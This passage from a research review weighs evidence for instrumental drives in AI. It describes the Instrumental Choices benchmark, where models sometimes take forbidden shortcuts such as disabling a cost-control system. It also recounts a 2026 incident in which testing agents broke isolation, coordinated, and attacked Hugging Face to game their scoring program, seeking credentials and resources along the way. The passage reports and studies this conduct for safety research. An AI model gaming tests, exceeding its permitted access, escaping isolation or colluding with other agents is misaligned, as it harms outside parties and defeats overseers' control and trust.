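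The fall at the end is evidence against the idea that any training by reward steadily strengthens instrumental behaviour, but not against Turner's more recent argument that training reinforces systems for gaining power when their tasks involve gaining it. Solving an equation doesn't require a model to collect resources or stay switched on, so the rewards in this training did little to encourage either. The model may also have become less likely to write about such plans while remaining able to make them. Alparslan and colleagues say that finding out would require looking inside the model.

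*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how ten models act in seven office and computing tasks, each with an approved method and a forbidden shortcut. In one task, the model has to save the results of a computation before a cost-control system ends the computation. It can ask for more time or disable the control. The prompts avoid dramatic threats, and a program checks what the model did rather than its explanations, which may not reflect its real reasons.

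With eight versions of each task and three attempts at each version, there were 1,680 runs. Models took the shortcut in 86 (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases, and three tasks accounted for 73. When the researchers blocked the approved method, so that only the shortcut could complete the task, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points, or 33 more cases in 210 runs. Telling the model that success was critical had no comparable effect.

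The economic reading of the drives would predict this rise in shortcuts when the approved method fails, because a shortcut is much more useful when nothing else works. A model merely acting out a story about a rebellious machine would have less reason to change its behavior based on whether the approved method worked. But a habit of trying another method when one fails would produce the same rise, and training could easily reward that habit. If models were weighing the value of the task against the rule, they should also take more shortcuts when success matters more.

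Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues included two versions that could help separate these explanations. Both allow the shortcut, but it helps complete the task in only one. A model that reasons from its goal should stop taking the shortcut when it doesn't help with the task, while a model that copies a familiar pattern might take it anyway. Even then, the benchmark would test only part of Omohundro's thesis, since several of the shortcuts break an ordinary office rule and don't protect the model.

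A low rate such as 5.1% is reassuring about these tasks but doesn't refute the thesis, since training may already have counteracted the drives. The tests could also miss rare cases. A model that never takes the shortcut in its 168 runs could still have a true rate as high as 1.8%, and the 1,000 runs in which Gemini complied are compatible with a resistance rate of 0.3%. At that rate, a system that performs a million tasks a day could resist 3,000 times a day.

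If a model had no training about shutdown, clearly knew how to prevent it, believed the situation was real and had a task worth protecting, a null result would count against the claim that the drives are very likely without safeguards. Zhou and Ackerman's checks on effort show one way to make a null result informative, because they first established that the behaviour could change and that the test would detect a change.

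### Motives in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent here is a running copy of a model that can use software tools. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt studied around 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote, including their reasoning, for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of the investigators work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

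Many of the agents had a task that was impossible to complete by the permitted method, so they looked for a way to get a passing score without it. The investigators used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and an agent could have several:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the program that would score them, or gaining access to it | 97 |
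| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared computing resources or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever they could find | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

This is the clearest case so far of AI systems seeking access and resources as a means to something else. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they often wrote that this was outside their task. They did it mainly because they hoped to learn how to get a passing score. They had been told that any method except the permitted one would fail, so they looked for ways to make it seem that they had used that one. Omohundro predicted that systems would get around narrow rules in this way.

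However, the agents' reasoning was often vaguer than Omohundro's argument suggests. Many had no clear idea of how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful. They may have been making a sensible bet on resources that help with many goals, or persisting out of a habit that training had rewarded. The inquiry did not cover how training produced the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues also didn't have time to check the classifications closely, and their analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

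The agents didn't consistently protect themselves. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to crash or end their own runs, because the results would help the others. One reasoned that the sacrifice was rational because its own chance of success was already close to zero. This is consistent with the shutdown calculation, in which an agent loses nothing by stopping if it can't achieve anything by continuing. Other agents gave up time or took risks for their peers without expecting to improve their own scores. The goal of passing their own tests doesn't explain this, but training might. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases.
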